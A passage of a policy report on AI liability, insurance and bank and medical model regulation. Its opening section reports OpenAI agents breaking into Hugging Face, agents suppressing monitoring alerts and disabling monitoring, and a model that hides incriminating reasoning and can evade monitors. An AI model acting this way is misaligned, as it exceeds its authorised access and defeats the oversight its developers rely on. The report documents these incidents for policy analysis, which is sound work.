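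OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

OpenAI made several of its main changes before California announced its investigation in September. On 26 August it reported that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published a week later, describes further controls on OpenAI's own use of the model. The company encrypted the model's files and began monitoring all the model's use of software tools, including its written reasoning. The monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also required the model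 to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

Most of these are controls around the model, but OpenAI also changed how it trained Astra. According to the system card, it improved Astra's behaviour at every stage from choosing training data to grading answers. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

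The lawsuit can't have caused changes that came before it, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble from the day of the break-in. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to make the changes, because the agents had compromised parts of its research systems and its internal safety rules required stronger safeguards for a model as good at hacking as Astra. A developer benefits more directly from being able to control agents that can damage its own computers than from protecting a stranger.

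California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, in addition to paying civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation by both entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled user as a violation.

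Such an order could require that agents stay inside the limits their developer sets, even when breaking out would help them finish a task. The lending bank had no reason to buy this kind of controllability. A judge could more easily require isolation and monitoring, which an inspector can check, than a particular result from training. But monitoring may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.

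Bonta's complaint also relies on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The attorneys general of the eight states likewise cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that a developer's records can be used against it in this way. But withholding information can also create legal risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators and had told the public about only 27.

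## What insurers charge for, exclude and ask to see

OpenAI can't yet know what the ChatGPT suits will cost. An insurer has to price such a risk before any verdict, and can refuse cover or ask for changes before offering it. If insurers charged less for AI that people can control and check, companies would have a reason to pay for those qualities years before a court ruled.

### How a premium can reward care

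Underwriting is an insurer's decision on whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. The customer pays a premium for the cover and usually bears the first part of any loss, called the deductible.

Cover can make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for most of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier example, a firm that spent x million dollars on care had a 1/(1 + x) chance of a $100 million accident, and it chose to spend $9 million. Suppose it now buys a policy with a deductible d of $4 million and a premium P. Its expected cost is

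x + p(x)d + P

If the premium doesn't depend on how much care the firm takes, the firm weighs the cost of care only against the deductible, so it spends $1 million on care and the chance of an accident rises to 50%. If the insurer can see how much care the firm takes, it can charge what it expects to pay out, p(x)(L − d), where L is the full loss. The firm's expected cost is then x + p(x)L, the same as without insurance, so it again spends $9 million on care.

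Insurance therefore passes on legal pressure only as far as the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. Trout lists the tools insurers have for this: deductibles, individual pricing, monitoring, conditions on cover, and refusing claims from customers who break the terms. Insurers can also fund safety research. An insurer would offer a discount for using a controllable model only if it could measure the model's controllability and had reason to think that controllability prevents claims.

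### The exclusions that began in January 2026

Until recently, insurers mostly covered AI without meaning to. Their policies didn't mention it, so claims fell under the general wording. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their policies about twenty years ago (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers responded to silent cyber by excluding hacking from ordinary policies and selling separate cover for it.

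Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms from a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the subsidiary introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Verisk summarised for the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management.

| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes, if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
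| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition could include the bank's loan tool, since it writes recommendations. But a wrongly refused loan usually involves no injury or damage of the kinds these policies cover, so the bank would lose little cover. A start-up selling a medical advice tool could lose cover for the claims it fears most.

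All three forms apply regardless of how good the AI is, so a medical tool that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations loses its cover just like one that gives it every day.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's applies to policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans, and it excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Berkley can refuse a claim if the claimant merely alleges that AI was involved. The specialty insurer Mosaic covers some software that contains AI but not the risks of large language models, which its head of European cyber insurance called "too much of a black box", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

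Insurers have prepared to use exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026. It cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers by April. But AIG, which filed for one, says it has no current plans to apply it.

The number of policies that now contain an exclusion is unknown. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three forms, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back because an aggressive exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. A co-founder of Testudo, an insurance start-up that sells replacement cover and would benefit from wide adoption, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms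 immediately.

One widely reproduced chart makes the gap in AI coverage look larger than it is. It matches 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these were unlikely to be covered even without AI. For example, a general liability policy doesn't normally cover patent infringement, but a specialist policy may. Trout found in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far.

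Insurers may exclude AI agents next. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI that acts on its own. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Policies that cover AI on purpose

A small market has developed for cover that ordinary policies may drop. The details below come from CSIS, Independent Agent and Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

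| Insurer | What the policy pays for | Limits and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than a level agreed in advance | Covers a defined use of AI; on sale since 2018 |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Claims over errors, infringement, defamation, injury, property damage and leaked data | Designed for companies that use other companies' AI |
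| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Cowbell | "AI Incidents", such as an agent exceeding its authority, and the claims that follow | For smaller American businesses, from 1 January 2027 |

Munich Re's policy rewards reliability most directly. Suppose the maker of a mortgage-screening tool promises lenders an error rate of no more than 2%, and Munich Re agrees to pay if the rate goes higher. The further the tool's error rate is below 2% in testing, the less likely Munich Re is to pay, and the less it needs to charge. But the toolmaker can also reduce errors by sending doubtful applications to a person. That may well be cheaper than paying for a better model, and it brings the model's developer no extra revenue.

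Cowbell's definition of an incident includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or failing to stay within established controls, which is close to a description of poor controllability. To claim, a customer will need to show what the tool had permission to do and what it did, so the policy gives customers a reason to write down limits and keep logs. It gives them less reason to buy a more controllable model, unless Cowbell offers lower premiums for using one.

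Few prices are public because specialty insurers usually quote each customer individually. A 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, gives a rough idea of what buyers would pay. It covered 600 corporate insurance buyers in six large markets. According to CSIS, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

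Those answers imply fairly small sums. If 10,000 companies that each pay $100,000 a year for liability insurance paid 10% more, insurers would collect an extra $100 million a year, but they would need most of it for claims and expenses. They would pass on only part of the rest to customers as discounts for using safer AI, and a frontier developer would capture only part of those discounts by charging more for its model. People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do.

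### What underwriters ask to see

Insurers have so far asked more about how a company uses AI than about the model itself.

| What the insurer looks at | Example | Mainly about the model or the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance in one defined use | Munich Re | The whole tool, including the model |
| Answers to structured questions on AI governance | Beazley | The deployer's procedures |
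| Who built and controls the model | AXA XL, whose AI cover is only for companies that develop or run their own generative models | Both |
| Outside tests, logs and written plans | AIUC-1 | Both, but testers see the finished agent |
| Records of AI lawsuits | Testudo | Neither |

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard for companies that sell AI agents. Its requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Outside testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or produce harmful output. The company also has to log what the agent does and plan for failures.

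An agent that fails one of these tests can pass after its maker adds a filter, so AIUC-1 creates demand for robust products more than for robust models. If the same underlying model caused many agents to fail, their makers might complain to its developer or switch to another model. That would give the developer some reason to train a more robust model, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

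Testudo promised customers it would not carry out invasive, time-consuming audits. This makes its policy easier to sell, but it means Testudo sees less of what its customers do, and a customer that improves its AI may get no discount. Before launching, Testudo said it would not yet insure developers of generative AI or companies that modify foundation models, so its prices don't directly affect the companies that train those models.

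Most insurers know less than these specialists. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market and found that underwriters collected little data on how their customers used AI. Frontier models are even harder to assess. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restrict access to some of their strongest models and public benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best ones.

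### Where insurance could improve safety most

According to Trout's article, insurance makes an industry safer overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. This requires that firms were taking too little care before they were insured, and that the insurer has the means and the motive to correct them.

Trout sorts accidents by size and by who is harmed. Insurers can add the least value when a product often causes small harms to its own customers, because those customers complain or leave. They can add the most when a rare disaster, costing more than $100 million, harms people who never bought the product. Companies face little market pressure to reduce such risks in advance, and confident founders tend to underestimate them.

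An insurer could also pay for research that rival developers won't fund. In the earlier example, none of the four developers would buy the $90 million training method alone, but an insurer covering all four could, because it would save up to $100 million a year in claims. Similarly, American car insurers jointly funded an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

But insurers cover rare disasters least. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on any single claim. Trout therefore wants governments to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. The rule would bar developers from relying on a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A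 captive has little independence from the company it is supposed to inspect. CSIS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives.

Trout works for AIUC, which would probably gain from more compulsory AI insurance. Trout says that the research was finished before the move to AIUC and that AIUC didn't pay for it. Trout also cites some outside evidence that such mandates can work. In a study of oil and gas drilling, an insurance requirement improved environmental outcomes.

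### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a firm may be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. To test how far this applies to AI developers, Trout asked which of them could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill. Trout chose that figure because the largest liability policies cover a few billion dollars, and a company could hardly buy more than $20 billion of cover even by combining several.

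In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion with annualised revenue of about $2 billion, probably couldn't without raising more money. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but was losing billions a year, and its survival would have depended on whether investors stayed.

Anthropic's financial position has changed greatly. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as its share price rose. A $20 billion bill would take about 15% of the $131 billion, but the rest isn't spare, because Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion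 on computing. OpenAI's position is less clear. Semafor reported that it had raised $60 billion by October 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much it has left.

Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets is not the main reason to insure frontier developers, and the new figures strengthen that conclusion. A company that can pay $20 billion itself already has that much to lose. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $1 trillion disaster, neither the company nor its insurers could pay. Trout expects insurers to do more good by correcting overconfidence, underfunded research and the race for customers.

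Anthropic's prospectus supports the claim that the market can't cover a disaster. In it, Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

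Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from investors' lawsuits, so they list almost anything that could go wrong. The insurance that developers have obtained is better evidence. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, or 1.5% of the sum in Trout's test. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. The prospectus also reports rising costs for insuring Anthropic's directors and officers. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims.

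### The warning from cyber insurance

Insurers have already tried to improve the security of a fast-changing technology, with poor results. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, 2025) examines that record. As CSIS summarises the paper's argument, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also paid customers' ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks.

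Competition explains much of this. An insurer that demands an inspection loses customers to one that sends a short questionnaire, and the first insurer may not know which security measures work. Testudo's promise about audits suggests that AI insurers already face the same pressure. Critics of regulation by insurance say that insurers sometimes encourage customers to hide information that could help a plaintiff, which would make AI harder to audit.

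CSIS replies that cyber insurers failed because they had no way to verify customers' security, no shared data on incidents and no standards that an auditor could check. It wants governments to create all three for AI, starting with a national database of incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form.

This reply is only partly convincing. Cyber insurers had about twenty years to build better checks and a financial interest in doing so, but they didn't. With a government database, AI insurers would know how often things go wrong, but they would still have to refuse careless customers who could buy cover elsewhere.

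Trout's single insurer would avoid that problem because its customers couldn't buy cover elsewhere. It would also have only a few developers to inspect, so it could study each model closely. But an insurer owned by the developers might be reluctant to punish them. The policies on sale now are mostly for deployers, and that market looks much more like cyber insurance.

Insurers might be able to estimate the cost of an AI disaster before one happens. For terrorism, the US government describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what they would lose. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes doing the same for AI. Such an exercise could help insurers estimate the size of a loss, but it would be much less useful for estimating how likely the loss is or how much the risk would fall with safer training.

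### A lack of data or a demand for reliability

Insurers seem to exclude AI because they can't estimate the losses, rather than because they want more reliable models. If they wanted reliability, we would expect them to cover reliable models, but neither Verisk's forms nor Berkley's exclusion includes such an exception. CSIS gives examples that range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost over a chatbot's false answer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An insurer with so little information about losses can't tell how large a discount to give for a safer model.

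Insurers also worry that one fault could affect many customers at once, and better average reliability only partly solves that. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $7 million and $13 million. If they all come from one fault that hits every company, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

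Training that halved the chance of the fault would halve the expected cost, but a year in which the fault occurred would still cost $1 billion. The insurer might care more about spreading its customers across several developers' models, or about testing each update on a few customers first. Developers could offer such staged updates without changing how they train their models.

Exclusions can still increase demand for safer AI, because they return the cost of accidents to the company that uses the AI. In the earlier formula, a firm that loses its cover weighs the cost of care against the whole loss instead of a small deductible. A hospital with large assets may then demand a safer model or stop using AI for some tasks. But a start-up with $200,000 in the bank has little more to lose than before, and its patients lose the insurance that might have compensated them.

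## Bank and medical rules when AI models change often

Insurers can't inspect much of a frontier model, so they mostly ask how a company uses it. American bank supervisors have asked for more since 2011, when the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) set out how banks should check their models. Its central practice is model validation, meaning independent testing of a model before and during use. Medical regulators rely on change control, the rules that determine which changes to an approved product need new testing or approval.

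Both practices work best when the company responsible for a model also controls when it changes. A bank or device maker that rents a frontier model doesn't have that control.

### How a bank validates a model

Suppose the bank's loan tool used a conventional scoring model, which turns 20 facts about an applicant into a probability of default. The bank would validate it roughly as follows.

1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with its purpose, owner, version and known limits.
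2. Testers examine its conceptual soundness, which means asking whether the design, data and assumptions suit the job. With 20 inputs, they can check the weight on each one.
3. They test the model on loans it did not learn from, including loans from a later period.
4. Once the model is in use, they compare its predictions with what happened, which bankers call outcomes analysis.
5. They keep monitoring it, because customers and the economy change.

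At every stage, experts independent of the model's builders look for faults and have enough authority to get them fixed. Supervisors call this "effective challenge."

Outcomes analysis can be quite conclusive. If the model predicts that 3% of 2,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 60 defaults. If defaults are independent, chance would usually move that number by about eight either way. A bank that sees 100 defaults knows the model is wrong and can adjust it, rebuild it or stop using it.

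### American supervisors left generative AI out

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps the steps above but is less demanding. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Customers Bank, OpenAI's lending partner, is slightly smaller. The agencies also say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

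A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance lists interpretability measures as one practical way to check whether a model is sound. If it covered generative AI, this could give banks a reason to ask frontier developers for such measures.

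The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about generative AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The federal government now calls AI "super intelligence" after an executive order. The framework mainly covers generative models and agents, including their use in credit decisions.

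The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A basic program that can move money may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal notes. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank "may" do, such as documenting an agent's permitted actions or adapting its checks to variable outputs and to outside models that change continuously. The framework creates no requirements, but a bank that wants to avoid problems with its examiners will probably follow much of it anyway. Nearly all of it concerns the bank's own controls.

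By June, examiners had begun to bring up AI in routine bank examinations (PYMNTS, 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Pressure on banks is therefore growing even though the written guidance has become weaker.

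### Britain's definition is wider

The Bank of England's equivalent, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024. Its five principles cover the identification and ranking of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility.

The main difference for generative AI is what counts as a model. The American guidance covers methods that produce quantitative estimates, while SS1/23 also covers methods with qualitative output, so a written recommendation to refuse a loan can fall under the British guidance. British banks are also expected to make sure that a supplier's model meets the same validation standards as their own.

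SS1/23 is a statement of supervisory expectations rather than a law, and it formally applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It gives those banks a stronger reason than the American guidance does to ask a frontier developer for test results and technical details. But a large British bank is a small customer for OpenAI or Google, so it may get the same documents as other customers.

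### Where a frontier model fails the steps

Xiao (2026) reports in *Model risk in the age of generative AI* that in April banks were already struggling to assess multi-purpose models. Several of the steps above are hard to apply to a frontier model, even for skilled testers.

Frontier developers disclose little about their training data, so testers can't be sure that a case is new to the model, and a good result may reflect memorization. If they test the tool on business loans from 2023, for example, the model's training data may include news of a borrower's 2024 bankruptcy. The tool would then look more accurate on that loan than it would be on a new one.

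The model's outputs also vary between runs on the same file. If it approves a borderline application in 90% of runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. The bank then has to validate a range of possible answers and decide which one the applicant gets.

One model may have dozens of uses. Validation concerns a particular purpose, so evidence that the model summarises bank statements accurately is of little use in judging how it handles complaints. A bank with 40 uses for one model may need 40 sets of tests, all of which go out of date when the model changes.

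The revised American guidance recognises that suppliers of conventional models may withhold their code, data or methods. It still advises banks to understand a supplier's model, including its development data, and to monitor its results. Testing inputs and outputs partly makes up for what a frontier developer withholds, but it can't show how the model will behave in a situation the testers didn't think of.

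### Seven months of use

A developer's timetable can be as much of a problem as its secrecy. Suppose a developer supports a model version for S months, the bank starts testing it d months after release and validation takes v months. The bank can use the version for

S − d − v

months. If support lasts 12 months, the bank starts after one month and validation takes four, the bank gets seven months of use.

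To avoid a gap, the bank must begin testing a replacement by month eight, so it has to choose one after using the current version for only three months. If it repeats this cycle, its testers will spend four months out of every seven validating the same loan tool.

Extending support to 24 months would give the bank 19 months of use. If each validation costs $300,000, the cost per month of use would fall from about $43,000 to $16,000, so the bank would pay up to about $27,000 a month for the longer support. The developer can provide it just by keeping the old version running, without training anything.

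Longer support would also fix a problem with outcomes analysis. Many bad loans take more than a year to default, so the bank may not learn how accurately a model version rated borrowers until after the developer has switched it off.

Developers' actual schedules have varied a lot. The table applies the same five months of waiting and testing to four models that developers withdrew from their own programming interfaces or cloud services in 2025 and early 2026.

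| Model version | Months available | Notice before withdrawal | Months of use for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview | 4.5 | 3 months | None |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 version | 12 | Date listed in advance | 7 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 12 | 2.5 months | 7 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 22 | 6 months | 17 |

GPT-4.5 was only a preview, and a careful bank wouldn't have built a loan tool on it. OpenAI kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4, by contrast, available to software developers for more than two years. The 12 months in the example are realistic, but the period varies by model.

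The notice given before a model is retired can matter more than the total time it is supported. Anthropic's standard promise was at least 60 days' notice. It announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's retirement on 13 August 2025. A bank that began a four-month validation that day would have finished in mid-December, almost seven weeks after the model was retired. Amazon's cloud service, which resells several developers' models, promised in its terms of service at least 12 months of availability and six months' notice, which would be enough time for this bank.

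### Reasons that outlast the model

The American duty to explain a refused loan comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the guidance that the agencies rewrote. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender isn't excused because its algorithm is too complex to explain.

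Other parts of credit regulation have loosened. In April the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models along with SR 11-7. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed narrowing liability for unintended discrimination under Regulation B while keeping the duty to give reasons. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's new framework recognises that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations but warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

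Frequent model changes make this duty harder to meet. Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used and its stated reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. An applicant can sue for up to five years. If the developer withdraws the model after 12 months, the lender can no longer rerun the model on the application to defend its reasons and has to rely on what it recorded at the time.

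Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to revisit an old decision, but Anthropic didn't promise customers access to the preserved models. A bank could reasonably pay for access, but the money would buy storage and computing, not a model that explains its decisions more faithfully.

If courts or examiners began testing whether a language model's stated reasons reflected how it actually reached its decisions, each version a bank used would have to pass. For now, the bank can avoid this by using a conventional model for scoring.

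### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed approach to changing models. Normally, the maker of an authorised device needs the agency's permission before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for planned changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how each will be tested and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If a change falls within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without another submission.

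For example, the maker of software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it every year with images from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to catch at least 92% of cases in a fixed set of 2,000 scans before it can go to hospitals. If the maker wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to make a new submission.

The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Most manufacturers still don't use the plans. About 10% of newly cleared AI devices had one in 2025, IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* reports. Of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 12 (14%) had records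 that referred to such a plan (Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026).

Very few of these devices seem to use a large language model. UpDoc, which helps adults manage their insulin, received clearance on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The company describes it as the first cleared software that uses language models to talk to patients. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* notes that the FDA classed it as a drug dose calculator. This means the language model could be handling the conversation while a fixed protocol sets the dose, but the classification doesn't prove that UpDoc works this way. Such devices are hard to count because the FDA is still exploring how to label those that use foundation models, its term for general-purpose models (AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives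 July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*).

A device maker that rents a model can't describe what the developer will change next, but it could describe a test that new versions must pass. Suppose UpDoc's plan allowed it to adopt any new version that gave no dangerous answers in 5,000 recorded conversations and passed a doctor's review of 200 more. The company would then want a developer whose updates reliably passed, because each failure would leave it on a version nearing retirement. If enough device makers had such plans, developers would have a reason to train new versions to keep the abilities and safe behavior of the old ones.

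The FDA hasn't offered device makers such a plan for rented models. In August it published a discussion paper with 26 questions on generative AI, many of them about other companies' models (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA asks how a device maker could detect and respond to changes in a supplier's model, and mentions contracts and technical controls. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the FDA states in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it proposes no change of policy. Covington thinks formal rules could be years away.

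The paper proposes a voluntary master file for frontier developers. A developer would give the FDA information about its model, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. This would help because device makers and the agency may not know how the underlying model works, as MedTech Dive points out. It could also save a developer from answering the same questions for 50 customers. A master file would make a model easier to audit, but it wouldn't require the developer to improve the model. Filing also wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

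Nobody can test every possible conversation, so the FDA is also considering an approach closer to how hospitals assess doctors. A device would first go through standard tests and then be checked in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. Monitoring after release might have to cover the underlying model as well as the device. Developers already train models to do well on benchmarks, so an official medical benchmark could influence training more than a documentation rule would. It could also lead developers to train models for the test, as Volkswagen designed cars for the emissions test.

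Doctors' and hospitals' groups have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that those companies are best placed to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups would benefit from this, but their argument is reasonable because a hospital, like the lending bank, can't retrain a model.

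### Five ways to cope with changing models

Banks and device makers can respond to frequent changes in several ways, and most of them ask nothing of the developer's training.

| Response | What it solves | What it asks of frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed version | Stops the model changing during and after validation | Nothing |
| Buy longer support | Spreads the cost of validation over more months | Nothing |
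| Rerun old cases on each new version | Shows which decisions would change | Possibly more consistent behaviour between versions |
| Use a smaller dedicated model | Lets the company decide when the model changes | Nothing, unless the developer trains the smaller model |
| Keep the frontier model out of the regulated decision | Avoids the hardest validation and explanation duties | Nothing |

Rerunning old cases, which engineers call regression testing, is the response most likely to affect training. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 past applications through the old version twice, and 15 recommendations change between runs. It then runs them through the new version, and 60 change. Most of those 60 changes come from the new model rather than random variation, so the bank can examine those cases instead of repeating the whole validation. If this cut validation from four months to two, the bank would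 get nine months of use instead of seven.

A developer could make such tests easier to pass by training each version to agree with the last one wherever the last one was right. But this restricts what the developer can improve, and most customers want the improvements. It also makes new models copy old ones where nobody has established the right answer, as with many borderline loans. Demand for consistency is therefore plausible, but probably weaker than the demand for better models.

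Rules that reward stability can also reduce safety by keeping a less robust model in use. A bank that stays on an old version for two years misses two years of training against tricks such as hidden text in payslips.

### What banks and hospitals have deployed

Surveys suggest that both industries use AI widely but keep generative models away from their most consequential decisions. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 British financial firms. Three-quarters already used AI, but foundation models accounted for only 17% of the uses. Firms rated 16% of their uses as highly important to the business, and only 2% of uses made decisions without human involvement. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because other companies had built it.

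These figures are old for a technology that changes so fast, and we can't tell from them whether rules or unreliable models kept the share of foundation models low. More recent American evidence is less exact. In December 2025 the OCC found that banks of all sizes were exploring AI and that some were using sophisticated models to improve lending decisions and detect fraud, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The uses Customers Bank has announced are close to lending decisions but don't replace them.

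Researchers found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Most of these models came from the hospital's supplier of electronic records. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. The models were mainly older kinds, which are easier to test than a chatbot. Since about four in ten of these hospitals did not check them for accuracy, few are likely to press a frontier developer for a more testable model.

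### More stable models, or fewer regulated uses

SR 11-7 could have kept frontier models out of American lending, since few would meet a strict reading of it. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which made these models easier for lenders to adopt but also removed a reason for banks to demand models they could validate. The FDA still requires evidence on each device, which is probably one reason so few devices contain a language model.

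Companies can also avoid the medical rules if their software doesn't count as a device. In January the FDA revised its position on which software that advises doctors is a device. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the change could allow wider use of language models in radiology. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal policy that lets some medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later. A developer has less reason to make its model pass a demanding test if its customers can sell the product without one.

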